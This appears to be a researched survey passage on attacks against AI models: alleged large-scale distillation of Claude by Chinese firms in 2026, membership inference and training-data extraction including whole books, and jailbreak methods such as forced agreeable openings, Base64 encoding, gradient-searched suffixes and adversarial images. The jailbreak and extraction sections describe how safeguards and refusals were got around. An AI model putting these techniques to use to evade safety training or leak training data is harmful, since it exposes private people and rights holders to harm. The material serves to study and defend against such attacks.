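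Two months later, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that such models had mostly copied ChatGPT's style. Imitation made them better at following instructions but did little for their factual accuracy, coding or problem solving. Paid human raters had trouble telling the difference, which helps explain why imitation had looked so successful. On this evidence, a company's advantage lay in its expensive pretraining, which competitors couldn't reproduce from a few thousand answers.

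But the same paper concluded that a group with an equally good base model could easily copy another model's behaviour. The hobbyists of 2023 had no such base model. The companies that US laboratories accused three years later pretrain large models of their own, so they come much closer to having one.

### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives on 12 February 2026 that the Chinese company DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on US models, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. OpenAI described a process that had moved beyond collecting answers to include large-scale data cleaning and further training on which answers were better.

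Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to three Chinese companies: over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and said the companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, often through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation queries with those of unrelated customers.

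The alleged prompts targeted the abilities that imitation had failed to copy in 2023. Anthropic said MiniMax focused on coding and using software tools, while DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning that could have led to a finished answer. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, which let it use the grades as rewards in training. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

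Anthropic accused seven Chinese laboratories in its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) and gave much larger numbers. The table shows the totals and periods from EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, and daily averages calculated from them.

| Company | Exchanges attributed by Anthropic | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
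| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports that Alibaba allegedly added the same instruction to every request to make Claude write out its reasoning before the answer, then used the results to fine-tune its Qwen models. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly forwarded their own customers' requests to Claude. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* adds that, according to Anthropic, SenseTime trained on Claude transcripts bought from data vendors.

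At an assumed five cents per exchange, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would have cost about $7.5 million, which is too much for a hobbyist but a modest expense for a large technology company. The true cost may have been lower, since US agencies say that Chinese companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among developers.

On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made their own accusation in a joint cybersecurity advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun. They described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy and said that the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

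EconoTimes reports that China's Ministry of Commerce called the US claims "groundless and legally unsound". Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China also threatened countermeasures if the United States used the allegations to hold back Chinese AI. Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about a further accusation in October.

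### How much of this can outsiders check?

Outsiders can check very little, because most of the evidence is in the accusers' logs. Anthropic says it identified the companies in February from network addresses, technical details of the requests and, for some campaigns, observations by other firms. Some of these details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This is a reasonable way to trace an attacker. The US agencies' agreement adds some weight, but less than an independent investigation would, because Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities.

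The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3. That can't be right for the original R1, which the advisory dates to early 2025, because OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of the DeepSeek models.

Even if every figure is accurate, a count of exchanges doesn't measure how much a model gained from them. Anthropic says that Alibaba also used Claude to develop its training software, and some of Moonshot's exchanges were used to answer real customers before they became training data. EconoTimes notes that neither disclosure measures how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole. Testing the claim that distillation is the "core" of these companies' strategy would require training the same model with and without the copied answers, which only the accused companies could do.

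Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter, and a political one because it argues that distillation strengthens the case for restricting chip exports to China. These interests don't make the accusations false. Large-scale copying is cheap, useful and hard to prevent, so somebody is probably doing it. The evidence that such campaigns exist is much stronger than the evidence for claims about what they achieved.

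### Limits, hidden reasoning and watermarks

A rate limit restricts how many queries one account can send, which works against an attacker with one account. At its peak, Alibaba's alleged campaign sent nearly three million queries a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 860 per account. A programmer using an automated coding assistant might send as many, so a limit low enough to stop the campaign would also stop some of the best customers.

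Owners therefore check accounts and look for patterns across them. One prompt that asks for a careful data analysis is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts are suspicious. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and exchanging information with other AI and cloud companies. Anthropic bans some networks within two hours of the start of a campaign, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*. Account checks can't stop a company from buying transcripts that honest customers made, as SenseTime allegedly did.

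Hiding a model's scores defeats the easiest attacks on its parameters, but someone training a student model on its outputs needs only the text of the answers. The equivalent defense for reasoning models is to hide the reasoning, because a student model learns more from it than from the answer alone. Attackers have tried to recover the hidden reasoning. According to Infobae, Anthropic said Moonshot had done this by replaying material from one session in another.

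Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) estimates that new safeguards have cut the data distillers harvest by 90 to 99%. KultureGeek describes several of them. Older, less protected models can no longer read reasoning produced by newer ones, and new accounts can't alter certain parts of an earlier conversation with the latest models. Two classifiers block requests meant to extract the reasoning. Anthropic says they wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of requests, which could still mean up to 10,000 in every ten million honest ones. Since 24 September, it has charged for some blocked requests so that repeated attempts cost attackers money, though customers blocked by mistake may also have to pay.

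Anthropic made the estimate itself and can count only the extraction it notices. If a 90% reduction applied evenly to a campaign the size of Alibaba's, the attacker would still get the equivalent of 15 million exchanges, nearly as many as Anthropic attributed to all three companies in February. Attackers can also turn to less protected models. Anthropic said that Zhipu gave up on Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model, and targeted the older Opus 4.6 instead.

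The US agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers so that the answers make poor training data. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) cites two such methods, one of which rewrites the model's reasoning. The agencies also warn that distillers already test the quality of what they collect to detect such countermeasures. If the owner wrongly suspects a paying customer, that customer gets worse answers without knowing it.

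A watermark may help to prove that a model was copied, though it can't prevent the copying. In *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues had a model slightly favour tokens from a list that changes at every step. Suppose the list always contains half the vocabulary. Ordinary text of 10,000 tokens would then contain about 5,000 from the list, with a standard deviation of 50. If a student model trained on watermarked answers picked up a weak form of the preference and used 5,300, the excess would be six standard deviations, which is very unlikely to be chance. The attacker can weaken this evidence by rewriting the answers or mixing them with other data. A watermark found in a student model also doesn't show who made the queries, because the student's developer could have bought the text or collected it from the web.

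### Who loses

The model's owner bears most of the loss, because it paid for the research and now has a cheaper competitor. Customers may benefit from the lower prices, especially if the competitor publishes its model for anyone to use. Computer Weekly and Tom's Hardware both point out that US companies have been accused of training on other people's work without permission, so not everybody sympathises with them. Tom's Hardware also cites a report that a US company, Thinking Machines, used Moonshot's Kimi to generate early training data for a model of its own.

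Anthropic argues that copying also puts the public at risk, because companies have released distilled models without safeguards to match their abilities, and people could use them for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The danger is plausible, but it depends on how much ability copying transfers and on the developer's decision to release the model without better safeguards. A company that built an equally capable model without copying could cause the same harm by releasing it without adequate safeguards.

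The clearest harm to third parties in these allegations is to their privacy. Customers of Moonshot and DeepSeek didn't know that their requests were going to a US company. According to The Free Press Journal, the forwarded material included working login details for a Russian government database and records from a Chinese police system.

Copying a smaller model can harm others more than its owner. Someone who extracts a bank's fraud detector can use the copy to prepare attacks that evade the original, as researchers did with Proofpoint's email filter, and the bank's customers may lose money. A copy can also reveal information about the people whose records the owner used to train the original.

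## What can an attacker learn about the data a model was trained on?

An attacker who can query a model, or has copied it, may be able to learn about the people and works in its training data. Membership inference means determining whether a particular record was in that data, so the attacker must already have the record. Training-data extraction means making a generative model reproduce text or images from that data. Extraction reveals more and may require little or no prior knowledge.

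Whether a person's record was in the training data can itself be sensitive. Oprea and Vassilev give the example of a medical study of patients with a rare disease, where anyone who learns that a person's record was included also learns the diagnosis. Membership inference can also be a step in extraction, because an attacker who has generated a lot of text with the model needs to tell which parts are real training data.

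### Guessing from the loss

Training lowers the loss on the training examples, so a model usually has a lower loss on those than on similar examples it has never seen. The simplest attack relies on this directly:

guess "member" if L(x, y) is below a chosen threshold

The attacker can calculate the loss from the model's confidence in the correct label. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) tried this on an image classifier they had trained on 25,000 small photographs, with another 25,000 held back for comparison. The attack was right about 60% of the time overall. On the 1% of photographs with the lowest loss, where it should have been most reliable, it was right only 48% of the time, because some photographs are so easy that the model has a low loss on them whether or not it trained on them. On the 1% with the highest loss, the attack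 was always right that the photographs were not in the training data, but revealing that a photograph was not used rarely harms anybody.

An attack's average accuracy can also hide serious harm. Carlini and colleagues compare two imaginary attacks. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else, while the other is right about each person 50.05% of the time. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first is a danger to anyone.

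They therefore recommend measuring the true-positive rate, the share of members the attack catches, at a very low false-positive rate, the share of non-members it wrongly flags. Suppose an attacker has a list of 10,000 people, 100 of whom were in the training data. A test that catches 10% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1% flags 10 members and about 10 non-members, so about half of the people it flags are members. A test with 60% accuracy might catch 60% of members and wrongly flag 40% of non-members. It would then flag 60 members and 3,960 non-members, so only 1.5% of the people it flags would be members. These percentages also depend on the proportion of members in the list. If half of the 10,000 people had been in the training data, about 99% of the people flagged by the first test would be members.

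### Comparing the model with its shadows

The loss attack fails because it applies one threshold to easy and difficult records alike. The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, which Carlini and colleagues introduced, estimates how a model would treat one particular record with and without training on it:

1. The attacker trains many "shadow models" on random samples of similar data, and includes the record in half of the samples.
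2. For each shadow model, the attacker converts the confidence in the correct label into log-odds, as in the three-query theft of a classifier, because these roughly follow a normal curve.
3. The attacker calculates the mean and standard deviation of the log-odds, once for the models that trained on the record and once for those that didn't. This gives two curves.
4. The attacker queries the target model and divides the height of the first curve at the target's log-odds by the height of the second.

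In an invented example, the target gives the correct labels of two photographs a confidence of 0.99, or about 4.6 in log-odds, so the loss attack would treat the photographs identically. For the first photograph, shadow models that trained on it average 5 and those that did not average 2, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The target's answer is about 27 times as likely if it trained on the photograph than if it did not. The second photograph is easy to classify, so the averages are 5 and 4.5, and the ratio is about 0.9, which is practically no evidence either way.

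Carlini and colleagues compared the attacks on two sets of photographs and one set of sentences from Wikipedia, using 256 shadow models for LiRA.

| Training data | Accuracy of loss attack | Accuracy of LiRA | Members caught by loss attack at 0.1% false positives | Members caught by LiRA at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 categories) | 59.4% | 63.8% | 0.0% | 8.4% |
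| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 categories) | 78.0% | 82.6% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| WikiText-103 (sentences) | 50.0% | 65.6% | 0.1% | 1.4% |

LiRA is only a few points more accurate than the loss attack on the photographs, but it catches members that the loss attack misses entirely. The attacker needs confidence scores and data similar to the target model's training data, but the two datasets don't have to overlap. Training a shadow model for CIFAR-10 took six minutes, so training 256 took about 26 hours of computing, and the attacker can use the same models to test every photograph. A version that needs less computing uses only shadow models trained without the record being tested, so the attacker can train them before choosing a record. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this version's true-positive rate was at most a fifth lower than the full attack's.

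LiRA was over a year old when NIST asked for comments, and the draft described it as the state of the art. It is still regarded that way at very low false-positive rates, according to *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026). The same paper found that LiRA's success is closely related to the ratio of a model's test loss to its training loss, which an owner can calculate without running an attack. But good average performance on new data may not mean that a model is safe. Carlini and colleagues found that at low false-positive rates, their CIFAR-10 models were easier to attack than models for ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, although the CIFAR-10 models did much better on new pictures.

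### The dispute over language models

Chatbots train on text that includes people's names, addresses and phone numbers, so a reliable membership test would be a serious problem for them. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested five attacks on open models with up to 12 billion parameters. They mainly reported the AUC, the probability that an attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. No attack had an AUC above 0.6 on any type of text except code from GitHub, where the highest was about 0.72.

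Duan and colleagues suggest two main reasons. Developers train language models on enormous datasets, usually in about one pass, so a single document leaves little trace. Documents also overlap. In Wikipedia articles that the models had not trained on, about a third of all seven-word sequences appeared somewhere in the training data. This overlap makes it unclear what "not in the training data" means, and the attacks handle the ambiguity badly. When the researchers changed a few words in a training document, the attacks confidently classified it as new, although a model that had memorised the original could still reveal nearly everything in it.

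Earlier papers had reported much better results, but they often used documents from before the model's training cutoff as members and newer documents as non-members. An attack can distinguish the two groups by their dates and subjects without detecting membership.

None of the five attacks trained shadow models, because training even one large language model is expensive. The models might therefore have leaked more than these attacks could detect. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues tested this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025). They trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters and attacked them with LiRA, generally using 128 shadow models at a time. LiRA clearly did better than chance, but with ordinary training its highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters. Its AUC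 for the largest model was 0.553.

Training on the same data repeatedly made the models more vulnerable. When Hayes and colleagues trained a small model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, the attack's AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. The AUC reached 0.797 for another model after ten passes through its data. Examples from late in training were also easier to identify than early ones, whose effect on the model had partly faded.

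Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA most confidently identified as training data for one model, 713 were. But half of all the texts in the experiment were training data. If only 1% had been, identifications based on equally strong evidence would have been correct about 2.5% of the time.

The two papers' results are more consistent than they seem. The attacks that Duan and colleagues tested were weak, but an attack that used far more computation did only moderately better. An attacker who ran LiRA this way against a commercial chatbot would have to repeat the chatbot's pretraining 128 times. The largest models in either study were small by commercial standards, so the results don't rule out a greater risk for today's chatbots. Larger models leaked more when Hayes and colleagues kept the amount of data fixed.

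Membership inference works much better on fine-tuned models than on pretrained ones, because fine-tuning often repeats a small dataset several times. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) uses the tokens that a model predicts wrongly. If the model trained on the text, it tends to give the correct token an unusually high probability even when it predicts a different one. On a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, the attack identified 66.3% of the training texts at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 17.5% for the best earlier method. It trains no shadow models and needs only two runs through a network for each text. Companies often fine-tune on data they want to keep private, such as customers' messages, so this result is more worrying than the ones for pretraining.

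Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that an attacker can also combine weak evidence from many documents. Suppose training on a paragraph shifts its score by only 0.2 standard deviations, which gives an AUC of about 0.56. The average score of 100 independent paragraphs varies only a tenth as much, so the shift becomes two standard deviations and the AUC rises to about 0.92. Real paragraphs from one book are not independent, so the gain is smaller. This approach can help a publisher check whether a developer used its catalogue, but it is little help to someone checking whether a single medical record was used.

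### Making a model repeat its training data

A generative model can memorise part of its training data so thoroughly that it will reproduce it. One way to measure this is to plant a made-up secret, known as a canary, in the training data. If the canary is a random six-digit number, researchers can rank all one million possible numbers by how likely the finished model considers them:

exposure = log₂(number of possibilities) − log₂(rank of the canary)

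A canary ranked first has an exposure of about 20. One in the middle of the ranking has an exposure of 1, which means the model has leaked almost nothing about it.

The standard test for real text is to give the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training data and check whether it produces the other 50 exactly. The probability of success is the product of those 50 tokens' probabilities. Even if the model gave every correct token a probability of 90%, it would produce all 50 only 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5% of the time. A high probability for a long, distinctive passage is therefore strong evidence of memorisation.

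An attacker may be able to tell that a text was in the training data without being able to extract it. Hayes and colleagues could not realistically extract any of the 713 training texts that LiRA had correctly identified. For the easiest one, an attacker would have needed about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of getting the next 50 tokens.

Two extraction results from 2023 were especially important. In January, shortly before NIST's call, *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* reported an attack on Stable Diffusion, an open image generator that starts with random noise and removes it step by step. The researchers chose 350,000 of the most duplicated pictures in its training data and generated 500 images from each caption. If many images from one caption were nearly identical, the model had probably memorised a picture. The attack was inefficient, recovering about 100 training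 pictures from 175 million generated images, but some of the recovered pictures showed real people.

The other result came in November, after the comment window had closed. Chatbots are harder to test than older language models because they tend to answer a passage instead of continuing it. Nasr and colleagues found that a simple, repetitive request could make ChatGPT stop behaving like a chatbot and produce training text. With about $200 of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 passages. The prompts were unrelated to the text that came out, and Nasr and colleagues counted only passages of at least 50 tokens that exactly matched text from the web (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026, *Extracting books from production language models*). The attack was more worrying for privacy than the standard test because the attacker didn't need to know how a passage began.

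### Whole books

Average extraction rates can mislead in the same way as average accuracy. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) estimated that Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, had memorised about 0.6% of passages from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books. But when they tested individual books, the model had memorised almost all of George Orwell's *1984*.

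They tested 200 books on 14 models. They moved through each book ten characters at a time and calculated the probability that the model would continue each passage exactly as the book does. The table shows how much of two novels is in passages that the models would reproduce with at least the given probability.

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
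| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

Cooper and colleagues got Llama 3.1 70B to write out nearly all of *Harry Potter* from only the first few words. But most of the models they tested had not memorised most of the books. The researchers also ran the test on books from 2025, which the Llama models could not have seen. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came near the 0.1% probability they required as evidence of extraction. This control rules out the possibility that the models were simply good at guessing how a novel continues.

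These were open models without a chatbot's safeguards. In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tested four commercial models by giving each one the opening words of a book and repeatedly asking it to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied, and their answers contained 76.8% and 70.3% of *Harry Potter*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers varied the request. After 258 variations, Claude produced 95.8% of the book. GPT-4.1 took 5,179 variations and stopped after the first chapter, having produced 4.0% of the book. The researchers counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words, so they probably underestimated how much the models reproduced.

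The figures can't be used to rank the companies, because Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each model and reported their best runs. Most of their experiments with other books recovered 10% or less. All four models are now old, so the results don't show how much current ones would reveal. But the experiment shows that safeguards on commercial models had not solved the problem two years after the attack on ChatGPT. The method still worked on some of the systems in December 2025, three months after the researchers warned the companies.

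There are easier ways to read *Harry Potter* than extracting it from a model. Extracting books mainly harms copyright owners, and developers too if courts decide that a model containing a book is an illegal copy. Two US courts have found that training on books can be fair use, but both noted that the plaintiffs had not shown substantial extraction. Ahmed and colleagues also cite a German ruling, under appeal when they wrote, that memorised text inside a model can infringe copyright.

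The more often information appears in a dataset, the more likely a model is to reveal it, according to Oprea and Vassilev. A famous novel is quoted on many websites, whereas a private phone number may appear only once. Results for books are therefore a poor guide to the risk for an ordinary person, although someone whose details appear on many pages may be at greater risk.

### Reconstructing records and inferring properties

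Attackers can sometimes reconstruct records from statistics alone. If a company publishes the total salary of ten employees and later the total for the nine who remain, anyone can subtract to find the salary of the person who left. Reconstruction attacks do this on a larger scale by combining many statistics into a system of equations. After studying this risk in its own data, the US Census Bureau added formal privacy protection to its 2020 census.

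Reconstruction from machine learning models is usually less exact. Model inversion searches for an input that is typical of a category according to the model, such as one person's face in a recognition system. The result may resemble that person without matching any training photograph. Other methods can recover actual training examples, but one assumes the attacker already knows every other example in the dataset, and another requires the model's parameters.

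Property inference reveals facts about the dataset as a whole, such as the proportion of customers in a bank's records who missed a payment. The attacker trains some models on data with a high proportion and others on data with a low one, then checks which group the target model resembles. An attacker who can also poison the training data can make the difference easier to detect.

In the draft, Oprea and Vassilev call it an open problem whether property inference poses a "real privacy risk" to the people whose data a model uses, and they think an accurate model must reveal some general facts about its data. The model's owner may have more to lose than those people. Carlini and colleagues mention a classifier trained on computer logs that could reveal whether the machines that produced them had received certain security updates, which would help someone planning a break-in.

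### A mathematical limit on leakage

Differential privacy limits how much one record can affect the result of training. Take two datasets that are identical except that one contains an extra record. For any group of possible models S, a differentially private training method must satisfy:

P(model in S, with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(model in S, without the record) + δ

The same must hold if the two datasets change places. A smaller ε (epsilon, which here measures privacy rather than limiting changes to an image) means stronger protection. The second parameter, δ (delta), allows for a very small chance that the protection fails.

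This directly limits membership inference. Let S be all the models for which the attacker would say "member". The probability on the left is then the true-positive rate, and the one on the right is the false-positive rate:

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

The table shows what this gives at a false-positive rate of 0.1% with δ close to zero. The last column is for the earlier example of an attacker with 10,000 names, 100 of which belong to members.

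| ε | Highest possible true-positive rate | Highest possible share of flagged people who are members |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 3% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 7% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 36% |
| 8 | No useful limit | 91% |

At ε = 1, even an attacker with unlimited computing power would almost always accuse the wrong person. At ε = 8, e^ε is nearly 3,000, and the guarantee allows an almost perfect attack. The US census used ε = 19.61. An attack may still fail when ε is large, because the guarantee covers the worst case and real attackers may be much less successful. But the protection then depends on how good the attacks are, since the guarantee itself rules out little.

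Owners choose large values of ε because smaller ones make the model less accurate. The most common method for differentially private training, DP-SGD, limits how much each example can change the parameters in one step and then adds random noise. More noise gives a smaller ε, but it hides patterns that the model needs to learn, especially rare ones.

The same inequality lets an owner use attacks to check a privacy claim. In the CIFAR-10 test, LiRA identified 8.4% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a ratio of 84. If δ is close to zero and the measurements are accurate, ε must be at least ln(84), or about 4.4. Such an audit can disprove a claim but not prove it, because a better attack might identify more members.

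Differential privacy protects individual records, not facts that appear in many of them. If ten records contain the same phone number, the guarantee weakens from ε = 1 for each record to ε = 10 for the number. It also doesn't prevent property inference or copying of the model.

### Removing duplicates and filtering answers

Removing duplicate documents before training requires much less computation and no added noise. Duan and colleagues found that membership inference was less successful against models trained on deduplicated data. Deduplication should also make extraction harder, because models tend to reproduce text that is repeated often in their training data. But it works best on copies of whole documents, and a well-known passage may appear in thousands of otherwise unrelated pages. Cooper and colleagues found that Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose training data did not include whole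 copyrighted books, could still reproduce passages from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama that one of those books quoted.

An output filter checks an answer before the user sees it and blocks text that matches a protected work. Filters can stop accidental copying, but Ahmed and colleagues extracted long passages from commercial systems that had safeguards of this kind. A filter that blocks only exact matches can miss a slightly altered copy, while a looser one will block legitimate quotations. To protect personal data, the owner would also need to know which names and numbers to block.

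Filters don't protect against membership inference, which relies on the model's confidence, not the text it generates. Hiding the confidence scores makes the attack harder, but researchers have developed versions that need only the predicted label. When Carlini and colleagues introduced LiRA, they left open whether label-only attacks could succeed at low false-positive rates.

Researchers carried out all the extractions described here. Copyright owners also have a reason to try, since text extracted from a model can serve as evidence in court. A criminal looking for personal data would probably get more from a stolen database, or from an AI assistant with access to somebody's email. But the victims of a successful extraction would be unlikely to notice it, because the attacker's requests go only to the model's owner, who may see nothing unusual in them.

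## How do users get chatbots to break their rules?

Researchers had to vary their request 258 times before Claude 3.7 Sonnet continued *Harry Potter*. The variation that worked was a jailbreak, an attack by the user that requires only the chat window every customer has.

### How a chatbot learns to refuse

After pretraining, a language model continues whatever text it receives, and it has learned from a web that includes instructions for many crimes. Developers fine-tune it on examples of instructions and good answers. People then compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict their choices as a score. They prefer refusals to dangerous requests, so refusals of such requests score highly. Finally, the developer uses reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely. For OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early model trained in this way, the training program maximised roughly:

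score − β × (distance from the earlier model) + γ × (fit to pretraining text)

The weights β and γ set how much the last two terms count. These terms keep the chatbot from drifting into strange text that scores well, but they also reward it for continuing text plausibly. Refusal is therefore only a strong tendency, and the parameters still contain the knowledge needed for the forbidden answer.

### Two weaknesses in the training

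In July 2023, during NIST's comment window, *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two reasons why this training fails. One is called competing objectives. A user can tell the chatbot to begin its answer with a cheerful agreement. The instruction is harmless, and training penalises a chatbot for refusing harmless instructions. After that opening, a refusal is unlikely, because few texts contain an agreement followed immediately by a refusal. This worked on 22% of 32 dangerous requests to GPT-4, but on only 6% when the required opening was a plain greeting. Another attack, which banned the usual wording of refusals, worked on 25% of the requests, but on none when its instructions were reversed.

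The other cause is mismatched generalisation, which means safety training covers much less material than pretraining. GPT-4 had learned to read Base64, a code that represents data as letters and digits, but its safety training probably included few dangerous requests written in it. GPT-4 complied with 34% of encoded requests that also asked for encoded answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, complied with only 3% because it usually couldn't understand the code.

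Combining several tricks worked best, succeeding 94% of the time on GPT-4 and up to 84% on Claude v1.3. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude against popular jailbreaks that ask a chatbot to play a character without rules, and all of these failed. But at least one other attack succeeded for each of the 32 requests. On 317 further requests, at least one of the three best attacks worked for 96% of them on GPT-4 and 99% on Claude.

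Wei and colleagues could not inspect how either company had trained its model, so their evidence for the two causes is indirect. The experiments with altered instructions support the competing objectives explanation fairly well, because small changes in wording had the predicted effect. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports evidence for mismatched generalisation from attacks that combine techniques a model can resist individually. However, these combinations may also exploit competing objectives, so the evidence doesn't cleanly separate the two causes.

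Wei and colleagues argue that larger models won't solve either problem and that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. For example, a filter that can't decode Base64 will miss a dangerous request written in it.

### Letting a computer find the words

People had written most of these jailbreaks by hand. Automated searches had done badly. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (June 2023), Carlini, Nasr and colleagues showed that the best search they tried made Vicuna, an open chatbot, produce chosen toxic words in only 8% of tests. To find out whether Vicuna was robust or the search was weak, they tested the search on an older model, using puzzles they had already solved by trying huge numbers of inputs. The search solved only 11% of them, so it was weak, and they conjectured that a better one would also succeed against chatbots.

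Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, published such a search the following month. It looks for a short piece of text to add after a dangerous request, and tries to minimise:

loss = −ln(probability that the answer begins with a chosen agreement)

Suppose the agreement has five tokens, each with a probability of 0.1. The model then produces it once in 100,000 attempts, and the loss is 11.5. If the added text raises each probability to 0.9, the model produces the agreement 59% of the time and the loss falls to 0.5. A model that has begun to comply usually continues, so the search does not need to specify the rest of the answer.

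Since tokens can't change by tiny amounts, the search uses the gradient only to estimate which replacement tokens might lower the loss. It tries several hundred of them, measures the actual loss for each, keeps the best and repeats. In the main experiments, this took about 256,000 runs through the model. The search also required the model's parameters, so Zou and colleagues used open models. They added up the losses for 25 requests to find text that would work with almost any request. One such text worked on 98 of 100 new requests to Vicuna, and another on 84 of 100 to Llama 2.

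The researchers then took text they had found using open models and tried it on commercial models whose parameters they didn't have. The table shows how often each model complied with 388 harmful requests, first without added text and then with at least one of four added texts.

| Model in 2023 | Request alone | With added text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 46.9% |
| Claude Instant 1 | 0.0% | 47.9% |
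| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 66.0% |

These figures are now only of historical interest. Zou and colleagues warned the companies before publication and expected their examples to stop working. The newer models of the time also seemed more resistant, but the researchers cautioned against concluding that safety training had improved. Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's answers, so it was a better substitute for GPT-3.5 than for Claude. Claude's website also appeared to filter requests before the model saw them. In one case, the researchers got past this filter by first playing a word game that gave the important terms harmless names.

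### Pictures as a way around the words

A chatbot that accepts pictures is easier to attack than one that accepts only text. A vision network turns the pixels into lists of numbers, which the language model processes together with those for the words. Because pixel values can change by tiny amounts, the attacker can use the gradient to calculate how to alter the picture to get the desired answer, as in attacks on image classifiers.

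Carlini and colleagues used this method to make three open systems begin their answers with toxic phrases. It worked every time, although two of the systems used Vicuna as their language model, and the text attacks had mostly failed against Vicuna. *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (2023), which also demonstrated the attack that June, attributes the weakness to pictures being continuous and having many dimensions. An attacker who adds 20 tokens of text makes only 20 choices, but can adjust more than 100,000 values in even a small photograph.

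A single picture can also work for many requests. *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs* (Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues, 2025) reported success rates of up to 93% on some models, and the pictures also had some effect on models that had not been used to calculate them. But an attacker still needs the parameters of at least one suitable model to calculate the picture. Carlini and colleagues could not test GPT-4 because OpenAI had not yet made the model's image feature generally available.

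### Classifiers that watch the conversation

Developers have since added separate classifiers, so an attack has to get past both the chatbot and the classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first such system, in which one classifier reads the request and another reads the answer as the chatbot writes it. To train them, a language model generates examples from a written list of what is allowed, such as explaining school chemistry, and what is not, such as purifying restricted chemicals. The examples include translations and known jailbreaks. After every token, the output classifier estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, and it can stop the chatbot mid-sentence. This helps against the text found by Zou and colleagues' search, because the answer is still harmful however strange the request looks.

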